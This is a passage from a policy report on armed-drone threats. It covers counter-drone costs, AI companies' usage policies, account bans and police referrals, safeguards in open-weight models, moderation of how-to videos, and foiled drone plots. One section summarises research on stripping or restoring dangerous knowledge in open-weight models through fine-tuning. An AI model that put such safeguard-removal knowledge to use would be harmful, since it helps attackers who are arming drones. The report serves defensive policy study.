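The results show much more about nuisance flying than about attacks. Law enforcement sources told the Miami Herald that the pilots cited in the first week were hobbyists who did not seem to intend harm, and CSIS judged that very few of the seized drones belonged to malicious operators. A defence that seizes 44 per cent of hobbyists' drones might do better against an attacker, because officers would use force sooner, or worse, because the attacker would be better prepared, and the published totals do not show which is more likely.

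The tournament tested whether agencies could work together. The FBI commanded the defences in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, while DHS covered the other eight cities. DHS had warned in May that uncoordinated systems could interfere with each other and leave gaps. Each city also bought equipment in a hurry, from a market that DHS had only begun to organise in January.

### The cost of protecting every site

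Kansas City's costs give an idea of what wider protection would require. Missouri received $14.2 million in federal money for equipment and trained operators. If nobody uses the equipment again, that is about $2.4 million for each of the six matches the city hosted. The 11 host states together received $250 million in federal money.

A country might want the same protection at 200 large stadiums, and then at 5,000 other places where crowds gather. Both numbers are round assumptions.

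| What the money would protect | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One host city | Published figure | $14.2 million |
| 200 large stadiums | 200 × $14.2 million | $2.84 billion |
| 200 stadiums and 5,000 other places | 5,200 × $14.2 million | $73.8 billion |

The current federal grant programme for local counter-drone equipment is worth $500 million, enough for about 35 sites at Kansas City's price. Staffing the sites would be just as hard as funding them. The World Cup had between five and six trained local officers per city. At that rate, 200 stadiums would need about 1,100 officers, and all 5,200 sites would need more than 28,000.

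The estimate is too high in some ways, because small sites need less equipment, nearby venues can share a team, and equipment bought for one event can protect the next. But it leaves out the cost of upkeep (which the grants to host cities do not cover), the cost of the federal teams, and the $100 million that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force committed to the tournament, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Getting Federal Funding to Fight Drones* (2026). Even at a tenth of Kansas City's price, protecting every site would cost $7.4 billion, about 15 times the grant programme.

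Counter-drone defence makes most sense for events whose time and place the police know in advance. Paterson and Khalil point out that each system covers a small area and needs constant monitoring, while domestic extremists have a vast range of possible targets. Protecting one event may save lives there, but an attacker willing to strike any crowd can choose another.

### Bystanders, aircraft and lawful pilots

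Armies developed most of this equipment for places with few civilians underneath. Over a full stadium, a damaged or jammed drone can come down on the crowd, and so can a projectile that misses. Jamming can also interfere with other radio users, including emergency services. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider a ruling behind the new police powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA argues that the ruling conflicts with court precedent and the FCC's own interpretation of jamming.

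Counter-drone systems operate in the same airspace as aircraft with people on board. Local police must file a plan and give notice before an operation, and must tell the FAA within five minutes of activating a system to stop a drone. If the decision takes 90 seconds, air traffic controllers might still hear about an interception only after it is over. The European Commission wants the EU's aviation safety agency to develop criteria for counter-drone systems so that they do not endanger aircraft.

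Remote ID reduces pilots' privacy because it shows people nearby where a pilot is standing. The FAA's 2021 rule allowed pilots to broadcast a temporary session number instead of the drone's serial number, but in March 2025 the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones* still described this as a future option. A session number would hide the drone's identity but not the pilot's position. Police equipment that reads a drone's signals also collects data, and the Justice Department and DHS asked for public comment on how long police forces should keep it.

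The American rules forbid police to use the new powers "solely" to monitor or interfere with people exercising First Amendment rights, such as free speech and protest. This protects a journalist filming a demonstration with a drone if the police have no other reason to act, but it gives less protection if they can also cite a safety concern, which is easy when a drone is flying near a crowd.

Drone restrictions and defences most often burden lawful pilots. A flight restriction with a radius of three and a half miles covers about 38 square miles, and the FAA issued nearly 250 temporary restrictions for the tournament, though those around hotels and training sites were smaller. Photographers, builders and farmers using drones in these areas had to stop flying or get permission. Mistakes also become more likely as more officers gain the power to act against drones. An officer with 90 seconds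 to decide may bring down a hobbyist's harmless camera drone over a crowd, and the falling drone could hurt people.

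## Safeguards on AI models and online platforms

Counter-drone equipment is useful only once a drone is in the air. AI companies and video platforms may encounter the drone's operator months earlier, as a customer who wants help with code or a viewer learning to fly. An AI company's options at that stage depend mainly on whether its model runs on the company's servers or the customer's computer.

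### Rules and refusals

The large AI companies have written policies that restrict violent uses of their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect in their current version on 20 November, forbid customers to develop, buy or use weapons, including conventional weapons, with the company's help. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed and bars customers from mounting weapons on drones, converting other hardware to deliver lethal force, or writing software for targeting or fire control. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits helping terrorism, violent extremism or illegal activity.

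Anthropic also has a rule for unarmed machines. If Claude steers a drone near people and nobody approves each command, a qualified person must be able to watch the drone and stop it at any time. The drone must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. A drone that Claude sent to search for people would break this rule if nobody could watch and stop it.

Governments can get exceptions to these policies. OpenAI approves some national security uses case by case, and Anthropic can adjust its restrictions in contracts with government customers. The policies therefore restrict who may use these models for military work, and a private person has almost no chance of qualifying.

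AI companies enforce many of their rules through the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence, but to answer historical and factual questions. Google combines protections inside its Gemini models with classifiers, separate programs that flag suspicious requests or answers.

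Refusals work best when a request makes its purpose clear, as a request for bomb-making instructions does. They work poorly for most drone software, because the code that keeps a camera pointed at a moving cyclist may be identical to code that guides a weapon. Questions about explosives can be ambiguous too. In January 2025 a man killed himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used OpenAI's ChatGPT to research explosives and possible targets (Lazzaro, 2025, *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*). OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given him only public information, along with warnings against illegal acts.

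Companies can make their models refuse more requests, but this also affects people with good reasons to ask. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they showed no violent intent. The company said ChatGPT would also stop reconstructing past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them, "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking" (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A historian or crime reporter therefore gets the same answer as a would-be attacker. Much of this detail is available elsewhere online, so the rule mostly slows both of them down.

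### The voice-controlled rifle

OpenAI has acted against at least one home-made weapon. A video that spread on social media in January 2025 showed an engineer, known online as STS 3D, telling a motorised rifle that attackers were coming from the front left and front right. The rifle turned and fired what appeared to be blanks at the walls. The engineer had connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API, a service that lets outside software hold spoken conversations with an OpenAI model.

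In *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, Tangermann quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company had identified the violation itself and told the developer to stop before the news site Futurism asked about it. The headline goes slightly further than the statement, which mentions a notice to stop but not the closing of an account. STS 3D did not respond to Futurism.

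The rifle was not an autonomous weapon under either the American or the ICRC's definition, because the engineer chose where it should fire and the model turned the spoken order into instructions for the motors. The case is also weak evidence that companies can find secret projects, because this builder had published a video of the weapon, which someone planning an attack would be unlikely to do. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, OpenAI said it had seen the video, though it did not explain how it found out about the project in the statement Futurism printed.

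The engineer lost the rifle's voice control along with access to OpenAI, but kept the rifle and its motors. Gizmodo pointed out that many open-source models could do the same job. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a partnership with Anduril to develop defences against drones, so it evidently objected to a private person making a weapon, not to all military work.

### Finding users and telling the police

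Companies that run their own models can look for dangerous users as well as dangerous requests. OpenAI's automated systems flag accounts, and trained staff then read the conversations in context, because a message that looks harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also describes both automated detection and human review. Companies can warn users, close their accounts or contact the police.

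Total ban counts give little information about weapons-related misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, nearly 8,000 a day, but this total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

Threat reports, in which companies describe the misuse they have stopped, are more informative. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven areas of misuse, including conventional weapons, from December 2025 to August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that only one case, which did not involve weapons, used Anthropic's most capable classes of model. This may be because those models had better safeguards or because fewer people had access to them.

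Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concerns hacking. OpenAI's reports deal largely with hacking, scams and propaganda, but two of their findings also matter for weapons. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024 and finds that they mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks" instead of gaining new abilities. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that some networks use several companies' models for different parts of their work, so each company may see only a harmless-looking fragment.

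Monitoring does catch people who are careless about what they type. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a propaganda campaign whose operators asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that revealed their own security practices. But bans can come late. The Russian freelancers already had working parts of their drone swarm software when Anthropic closed their accounts, and closing an account does not remove code the user already has.

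The hardest decision for companies is when to report a user to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user for violent content. After a human review the company closed the account, but it did not contact the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the attacker had used a second account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public. By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its reporting criteria, so a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time to be reported. O'Leary wrote that the company would now report the first account.

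OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or two or three a day. It has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one report per million users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists only 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of the year. Police can rarely request data on a plotter they don't know about, so they depend on companies to report such people.

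It is unclear how many of the 200 reports concerned real plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the number of arrests, the countries involved or a figure for any earlier quarter. The company has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to including these details.

In one reporting case that OpenAI cites as a success, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly talked to ChatGPT about murdering his young son and attacking the police. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without the chatbot's replies. In Florida, a woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). A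 lower threshold for reporting might have led police to the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it would also bring more people to police attention for fantasies, anger or bad jokes.

### What happens after a download

A company gives up nearly all of these controls when it publishes a model's weights. It also loses the ability to fix a weakness for every user at once, as it could with a model it hosts. It can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working.

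Government rules for advanced AI mostly miss such models as well. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that these rules assume dangerous AI will need enormous amounts of computing, which regulators can see and count. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. AlexNet, the model that began the modern era of image recognition in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷, or 20 million times fewer. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times fewer calculations than it had needed.

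Language models are also getting cheaper to train. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every 8.4 months, and a separate forecast that the cost falls about a thousandfold in five years. At the first rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 2^(60/8.4), or about 140, over five years, so cheaper computing would have to supply the remaining factor of seven. Kembery cautions that progress could level off. If it doesn't, a threshold based on the number of calculations used in training will cover fewer and fewer of the models that can do a given task.

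### Tests of safeguards that stay in the model

A developer can still try to make a model safer before publishing its weights. One way is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with text related to biological weapons removed. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of extra training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). This was more than ten times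 better than safeguards that developers add after the main training.

Filtering training data cannot fix a model that has already been trained. Tamirisa and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), retrained an existing model so that later modification would not easily restore its dangerous knowledge. The safeguard survived most of their tests, some of which ran for thousands of training steps, but the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from about 67 to about 55 per cent. A few months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of the tests with small changes and found the protection much less durable. A developer's own tests are poor evidence that a safeguard will last, because people who want to remove it will try things the developer did not.

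Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models in years, its researchers assumed that someone would remove the safeguards. They therefore trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. This version still did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI already offered on its own servers, and the company went ahead with the release.

No developer appears to have published a similar worst-case test for conventional weapons. Anthropic's simulated drone trials come closest, since they included an open-weight model, but Anthropic did not train that model for the task. Fishman recommends that researchers include open models in their risk evaluations. A result for one model would soon go out of date, but results for successive models would show whether open models were catching up with the best hosted ones.

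### Rare knowledge and ordinary skills

Filtering training data works in biology because the dangerous knowledge is rare and concentrated in specialised papers. A model can explain photosynthesis or write a business letter without being trained on those papers.

Hacking is a harder case because it draws on ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, and the removal took back 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Most of the gain in hacking evidently came from the model's general improvement,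 which Moonshot had no wish to remove. The cost to other abilities seems to have been small, since Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on one independent ranking in early December, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

AI models that recognise people and vehicles have ordinary uses. Cars use them to brake for pedestrians, phone cameras to focus on faces, and rescue drones to find lost walkers. In 2024 the American road-safety regulator adopted a rule requiring new cars to detect pedestrians and brake for them in daylight and darkness. A model that can do these things would recognise people equally well for an attacker, and removing pictures of people from its training data would make it useless for all of these purposes.

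| Ability | Where a model learns it | Effect of filtering | Cost to other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about biological weapons | Specialised papers and manuals | Large, and it survived 10,000 steps of further training | None observed |
| Hacking | Security material and ordinary programming | Score fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent | Apparently small |
| Making explosives | Chemistry texts, manuals and websites | Not well tested in public | Probably small |
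| Recognising people and vehicles | Ordinary photographs and videos | Works only if it removes the ability for everyone | Cars, cameras and rescue drones would stop working properly |

A developer could remove only a model's ability to recognize military vehicles, which would barely affect carmakers but would mainly protect armies. An attacker targeting a crowd or a line of traffic would need only the parts of the model that civilians also use.

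The table also suggests that safeguards on language models could help most against home-made armed drones by blocking instructions for making explosives, which have few innocent uses. Help with the aircraft and its software is hard to separate from ordinary engineering. Filtering explosives instructions would reinforce the existing controls on chemicals, though the benefit would be limited if the same instructions were easy to find online. Any benefit would also apply to bombs that do not involve drones.

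### Licences and sites that host models

A model's licence sets legal conditions on its use. The licence for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, forbids military use and weapons development. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it. A licence is more useful against companies, which have assets, lawyers and reputations, than against someone planning a murder, who is unlikely to be deterred by one.

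Many perception models are released without even a licence term banning use in weapons. The Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open-source software rules out licences that restrict particular fields of use, so a developer who bans weapons cannot call the software open source. Companies that combine hundreds of programs also tend to avoid custom terms. Joseph Redmon, who created one of the best-known families of object-recognition models, announced in 2020 that he had stopped working on computer vision because of military uses and privacy concerns. Other people continued to develop the models, and anyone could still download the old ones.

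Companies that host open models are another possible point of control, and Fishman proposes that they track abuse. Some run the models on their own servers and sell access. They can see what customers ask, refuse requests, close accounts and call the police, much as OpenAI can, though Fishman considers their safeguards less mature than those of the leading AI companies. Other hosts only store files for people to download, and they cannot see how anyone uses a model after downloading it.

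The strongest open language models need expensive computers, so a small group might well pay a company to run them. Fishman expects better monitoring by such companies to slow dangerous users down, although it cannot prevent terrorists from running models on their own machines. This monitoring is largely irrelevant to small perception models, which run on cheap devices.

Sites that host AI models can remove a model, restrict who may download it or respond to complaints. Hugging Face, the largest, listed more than two million models by 2025. In 2022 it blocked downloads of a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board, but more than a thousand people had already downloaded it. Models for making deepfakes, which are fake images of real people, have spread more widely. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute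 found almost 35,000 such models available to download, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022.

Many of those models carried the name of the person they imitated, so moderators could see what they were for, but a model that recognises cars gives no such clue to its purpose. Moderators could reasonably remove a model whose uploader advertised it for killing people, which would make a finished weapon system harder for a novice to find. That matters if one skilled builder could otherwise supply many imitators, as Russell warned in 2022. However, a more cautious uploader would probably describe the same file as traffic software.

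### The case for open models

Open models have large benefits, most of which would disappear under rules strict enough to keep the models from a determined attacker. For example, a rescue team can use a perception model in a flooded valley where the phone network is down. Kembery lists privacy, ease of auditing, and lower cost and energy use among the advantages of small models, and warns that heavy regulation can concentrate power in a few organisations.

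Safety research needs open weights too. Outside researchers could check the durability of Tamirisa's safeguard because they had the model. With a hosted model, they can do only what the company allows, and the company can change the model or withdraw access at any time. A university, a small firm or a country without its own AI industry may reasonably want a model that nobody else can switch off.

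The U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. Models have become much more capable since then, so the conclusion does not settle whether to restrict language models. The reasoning still holds for perception models, because their benefits are widespread, new versions add little to what an attacker could do with older ones already available for download, and no country could recall existing copies. A national ban would also leave foreign models available, including those from China.

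The strongest objection is that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that proves more dangerous than expected, whereas a company can remove a harmful feature from its own servers within hours. This is a good reason to test the most capable language models thoroughly before release. The objection is much weaker for another program that recognises cars, because thousands already exist. Fishman fears autonomous attacks by terrorists, but also wants governments to restrict how people use models instead of how developers train them, and proposes making malicious fine-tuning a crime.

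### Combat footage and how-to videos

Video and social media platforms also spread drone skills. GNET describes online communities far from the war in Ukraine that share footage from it, along with tactical analysis and technical advice. Anyone can watch this footage, including Mexican cartels. Many of the young drone crews in Myanmar learned partly from YouTube tutorials.

Platforms are best at removing exact copies of material they have already identified. After the Christchurch mosque attacks in New Zealand in March 2019, Facebook said that it had removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked before anyone could see them. The other 300,000 got through at first. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, partly to share digital fingerprints of such files. Fingerprints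 do little to stop instructional videos, because a new video can teach the same lesson as one that a platform has removed.

Moderators therefore have to judge what a video teaches and why. YouTube bans videos that show viewers how to build a bomb but allows some violent footage if it has news or educational value. The EU's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, gives platforms one hour to remove material after an official order. It covers instructions for making or using weapons, but only if their purpose is to help commit terrorist offences. It exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research.

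Videos about assembling a racing drone or repairing its motor rightly fall outside these rules. Hobbyists, farmers and volunteers in Ukraine use the same tutorials, and removing them would anger millions of people while depriving attackers only of information they could get from a manual. Instructions for arming a drone are easier to separate from the hobby, so moderators can remove them with much less disruption to other users. The distinction between rare and ordinary knowledge applies here much as it does to AI training data. One difference is that a platform can remove a video years after someone posted it, although viewers may have saved copies.

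Nobody appears to have measured whether removing drone videos reduces attacks. The effect would be hard to isolate because armed groups also learn from private channels, from one another and from visiting trainers, as some groups in Africa did. Ukraine's army publishes videos of its own strikes to raise money and morale, so some of the most instructive footage comes from a government.

The loss of evidence caused by removing combat footage is better documented. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) reports that 619 of the 5,396 pieces of online content the organisation had cited as evidence in its reports since 2007, or 11 per cent, had disappeared. The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of war crimes, estimated that about a fifth of the YouTube videos it had saved were no longer online. Some uploaders may have deleted their own videos, but platforms' automated systems removed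 many others, and some of those systems act before anyone has seen the video.

The same problem affects evidence about drones. Human Rights Watch's investigation of Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson relied partly on videos that the pilots' supporters had posted as propaganda on Russian military channels on Telegram, a lightly moderated messaging service. Investigators used the videos to establish where and how the attacks had happened. If Telegram had deleted them immediately, fewer people would have seen the propaganda, but the victims would have lost some of the best evidence of who attacked them. Human Rights Watch wants platforms to pass what they remove to an independent archive that investigators and researchers can use. Platforms could then take down footage quickly without destroying evidence, although someone would have to pay for the archive and decide who could see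 it.

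## Policing, intelligence and criminal law

A warning from an AI company or a chemical supplier is useless unless detectives follow it up, and they can hold a suspect for long only if prosecutors have an offence to charge. Police in countries at peace have stopped at least seven alleged or proven plots involving an armed drone. These cases are the best evidence of how such plots are discovered and how early the law allows police to act.

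### Seven plots

Paterson and Khalil list six of the plots. A seventh, against a fight night at the White House, came to light in June 2026, three months after they published their brief. Courts convicted the plotters in the four cases from 2011 to 2024, while the cases from 2025 and 2026 are still allegations.

| Plot | Stage reached | How police learned of it | AI or autonomy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
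| Pentagon and U.S. Capitol, 2011 | The plotter took delivery of explosives from undercover agents | Informant, then undercover agents | Satellite navigation to fixed points, no AI | Convicted: 17 years in prison |
| British student, 2023 | He had built a drone for Islamic State | Unclear from public accounts | None reported | Convicted: life, with a minimum of 20 years |
| Phoenix Pride festival, 2024 | He had received bomb-making supplies, but no report mentions a finished drone | His mother | None reported | Convicted of threats: nearly two years |
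| Nashville electrical substation, 2024 | The drone was switched on beside a fake bomb | Informants, then undercover agents | None reported | Pleaded guilty in 2025, with a maximum sentence of life |
| Belgian politicians, 2025 | Alleged plan to attack with a drone-borne bomb | Unclear from public accounts | None reported | Allegation: no reported verdict |
| Queensland, Australia, 2025 | Police allegedly found 20 kilograms of explosive material, home-made guns and a bomb mounted on a drone | Unclear from public accounts | None reported | Allegation: seven arrests, no reported verdict |
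| White House fight night, 2026 | Alleged plotters had guns and one drone, with no confirmed explosives for it | One suspect's mother | None reported | Allegation: eight men indicted |

Public accounts of these cases mention no perception model and no drone that would have chosen its own target. In the 2011 plot, the American Rezwan Ferdaus planned to fly model aircraft into the Pentagon and the Capitol using satellite navigation. Because the targets were stationary, he needed neither AI nor much piloting skill. Still, the accounts are only moderate evidence that nobody used AI. Prosecutors who can show a jury a drone and a bomb have little reason to describe the software, and a plotter might have asked a chatbot for help without it coming up in court.

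A conviction does not always confirm the allegations about a drone. Marvin Jalo was 17 when police arrested him over the Phoenix plot. Prosecutors said, according to Fox News, that he meant to carry explosives on a "bomb drone". He told police that extremists had been recruiting him but that he needed to learn and prepare more before taking part in an attack. ABC15's *Man pleads guilty to terroristic threats toward Phoenix Pride celebration in 2024* (2025) reports that he admitted making a terroristic threat and attempting to make one. His plea therefore does not establish that he could have built the drone or had tried to.

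Paterson and Khalil write that violent plots involving drones have increased sharply over the past five years. Five of the six plots they list date from 2023 to 2025, which is consistent with an increase, but six is a small number. Detectives and journalists are also more familiar with drones now, so they are more likely to notice one in a case that is mainly about something else.

### The alleged White House plot

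Drones can play only a small part in what the press calls a drone plot, as the most recent case shows. On 14 June 2026 the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), an American mixed martial arts company, held a show on the White House lawn with President Trump in the audience. Prosecutors allege that men who had met online planned to force an evacuation with explosive drones and then have snipers shoot officials in the crowd.

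The plotters' alleged spending suggests they took guns and other gear more seriously than drones. According to the Justice Department's *Two Inland Empire Men, Three Others Arrested and Charged in Plot*, one defendant wrote that $1,300 would buy "the drones and the charges", and another proposed five teams of three, each with a drone operator. That is $260 per team for drones and explosives. Tycen Proper, a 19-year-old from Ohio, had alone spent about $3,000 of his high-school graduation money on guns, ammunition, body armour, food and camping gear, according to WYSU's *Ohio mom tipped off law enforcement to alleged UFC fight attack plot* (2026).

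The drone news site DroneXL (2026) compared the criminal complaints with the early headlines. It found that the alleged planner claimed to have one drone and to be working on more, but that the complaints described no confirmed explosive drone. FBI agents had seized rifles and thousands of rounds of ammunition. DroneXL's article covered only the first five arrests. The Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri* adds allegations that one man conspired to obtain and fly the drones and that another agreed to make parts for them. These allegations make the drone plan look somewhat more serious than DroneXL judged, though agreeing to make parts falls far short of having a working weapon.

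The Associated Press' *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026) found the court record unclear on how close the group came to carrying out an attack. The federal prosecutor in charge thought it "pretty likely" that at least one person would have driven to Washington to do something. A lawyer for Chandler Scaggs, one of the alleged snipers, said the severity of the charges did not match his client's naivety. Scaggs and Proper have both pleaded not guilty.

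### How police found out

The White House investigation began when Proper's mother called the police because his gun purchases and online activity worried her. Officers visited the family's home on the night of 10 June and learned that he planned to leave that weekend to meet people he knew only from the internet. The FBI identified another suspect from messages on Proper's phone, and agents arrested five men in four states before the show began.

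Arresting Proper alone might not have stopped the plot. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies* (2026), Scaggs had expected Proper to drive him to Washington and, when Proper went silent, arranged for someone else to pick him up. Police also had to work out who in the group's chats was serious. sUAS News' *FBI thwarts multi-drone terror plot targeting Trump’s White House UFC event* (2026) reported, citing anonymous officials, that at least 23 people were in those chats, and the grand jury indicted eight.

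Jalo's mother turned him in too, according to 12News' *17-year-old accused of planning to bomb Phoenix Pride Festival*. In the Nashville case, Skyler Philippi, a white supremacist in his twenties, came to the FBI's attention for reasons unrelated to the drone. An informant heard in June 2024 that he wanted to commit a mass shooting at a community centre. Philippi first mentioned attacking substations the following month, to a second informant, and he settled on a drone because he thought guns would not do enough damage.

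Of the four cases whose origins are public, two began with information from the suspect's mother and two with an informant. None began with a drone purchase, a drone sensor or a report from an AI company. In the Ohio case, the suspicious purchases were of guns, and the person who noticed them lived with the buyer. A parent can notice a pattern of purchases and changes in a son that a shop assistant handling one sale cannot.

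This way of finding plots depends on plotters having other people around them. Suppose each member of a group has a 5 per cent chance of giving the plan away, through a worried relative, a careless message or a change of heart. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* members does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each person in a plot independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of discovery is 54 per cent for the 15 people in the alleged White House plan. Replacing the five drone operators with software would shrink the group to ten and lower the chance to 40 per cent. Autonomy and AI assistants could therefore make plots harder to discover even if they did not improve the weapon. But a lone plotter's family may still notice, and so may the company running a hosted chatbot if the plotter asks it for help.

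Relatives who call the authorities risk sending a family member to prison. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Prison time for Phoenix Pride threat suspect* reports that Jalo was sentenced to nearly two years, with credit for time served, and probation. Proper could spend his life in prison if a jury convicts him. Some parents will wait and hope the problem passes. Britain's Prevent programme takes referrals about people who seem drawn to terrorism and can offer them mentoring without a prosecution. That may make an early call easier, but the programme can do less for a family that discovers the problem four days before an attack.

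### Missing plots and undercover agents

A list of foiled plots includes only those that police discovered and made public. In 2022 the FBI said it was tracking several domestic plots to arm drones with home-made bombs, yet Paterson and Khalil's list contains no foiled plot between 2011 and 2023. Some of the FBI's cases may have ended in charges that did not mention a drone, and others without charges.

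Police sometimes find a drone without identifying its operator. In 2020 a drone crashed near an electrical substation in Pennsylvania, and federal agencies later concluded that somebody had probably meant to damage the equipment. Paterson and Khalil attribute the incident to far-right extremists, but according to the agencies' 2021 bulletin, nobody had identified the operator.

Most undetected plots to arm a drone have probably come to nothing so far, since a drone bombing in a peaceful city would be hard to overlook. The nearest example is from Venezuela, where in 2018 attackers linked to military defectors sent two explosive drones at President Nicolás Maduro and failed to kill him. In other attacks that police did not prevent, the drone carried only a camera. The man who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used a drone to scout his targets beforehand, as did a gunman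 who tried to kill Trump in 2024.

Undercover operations distort the record in the other direction, because agents may supply what a plotter could not have obtained. Philippi built and test-flew his own drone and bought powder for pipe bombs. But he ordered plastic explosives from undercover FBI employees, and the pipe bombs he took to the substation in November 2024 were inert devices supplied by the undercover operation, as Nashville Scene reported. According to the Justice Department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon*, he was about to attach the explosives when agents arrested him. His conduct is strong evidence that he intended an attack, but much weaker evidence that he could have carried it out alone.

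Undercover cases can overstate the threat, because some plotters may be unable to obtain a working explosive without help. If only one in five could do so, ten undercover cases that ended with an armed drone would correspond to about two real attacks.

Human Rights Watch reported in 2014 that nearly half of federal terrorism convictions since September 2001 had come from cases involving informants, and that in almost 30 per cent an informant had played an active part in the plot. It especially criticised the operation against Ferdaus, because an FBI agent had told Ferdaus's father that his son obviously had mental health problems. Philippi complained in a letter to the judge that undercover agents had violated his right to due process, but still pleaded guilty, according to NewsOne's *White Supremacist Pleads Guilty To Attempted Power Grid Attack*.

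American defendants can argue entrapment, but the defence fails if prosecutors prove that the defendant was already inclined to commit the crime. Philippi had talked about mass murder before the undercover employees became involved, so he would have had difficulty arguing entrapment. There is also a good argument for undercover operations, since a person looking for explosives may eventually find a real supplier, and agents who control the bomb can wait for clear proof without endangering anyone.

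### The offences available

Prosecutors have several offences to choose from, and most of them depend on a weapon, an explosive or proof of what the suspect intended.

| Offence | What prosecutors must show | Does it cover an unarmed autonomous drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Flying an armed drone (American aviation law) | The drone carried a dangerous weapon while somebody operated it | No |
| Possessing a bomb or explosives | Possession without a licence or lawful reason | No |
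| Attempt | Intention, and a substantial step towards the crime | Only with proof of a planned attack |
| Conspiracy | An agreement between at least two people to commit a crime | Not if one person built it alone |
| Preparing terrorism (Britain, Australia) | Conduct that prepares for terrorism, and in Britain an intention to commit it or help others do so | Only with proof of a terrorist purpose |
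| Material support (United States) | Help given for a terrorist crime, or knowingly given to a listed foreign group | Only with proof of whom or what it was for |

The US Congress banned flying armed drones in 2018, but the ban carries only a civil fine of up to $25,000 and doesn't cover building one. The heavy penalties come from laws about the payload. Prosecutors charged Philippi with attempting to use a "weapon of mass destruction", which in American law includes almost any bomb. The charge allows a life sentence.

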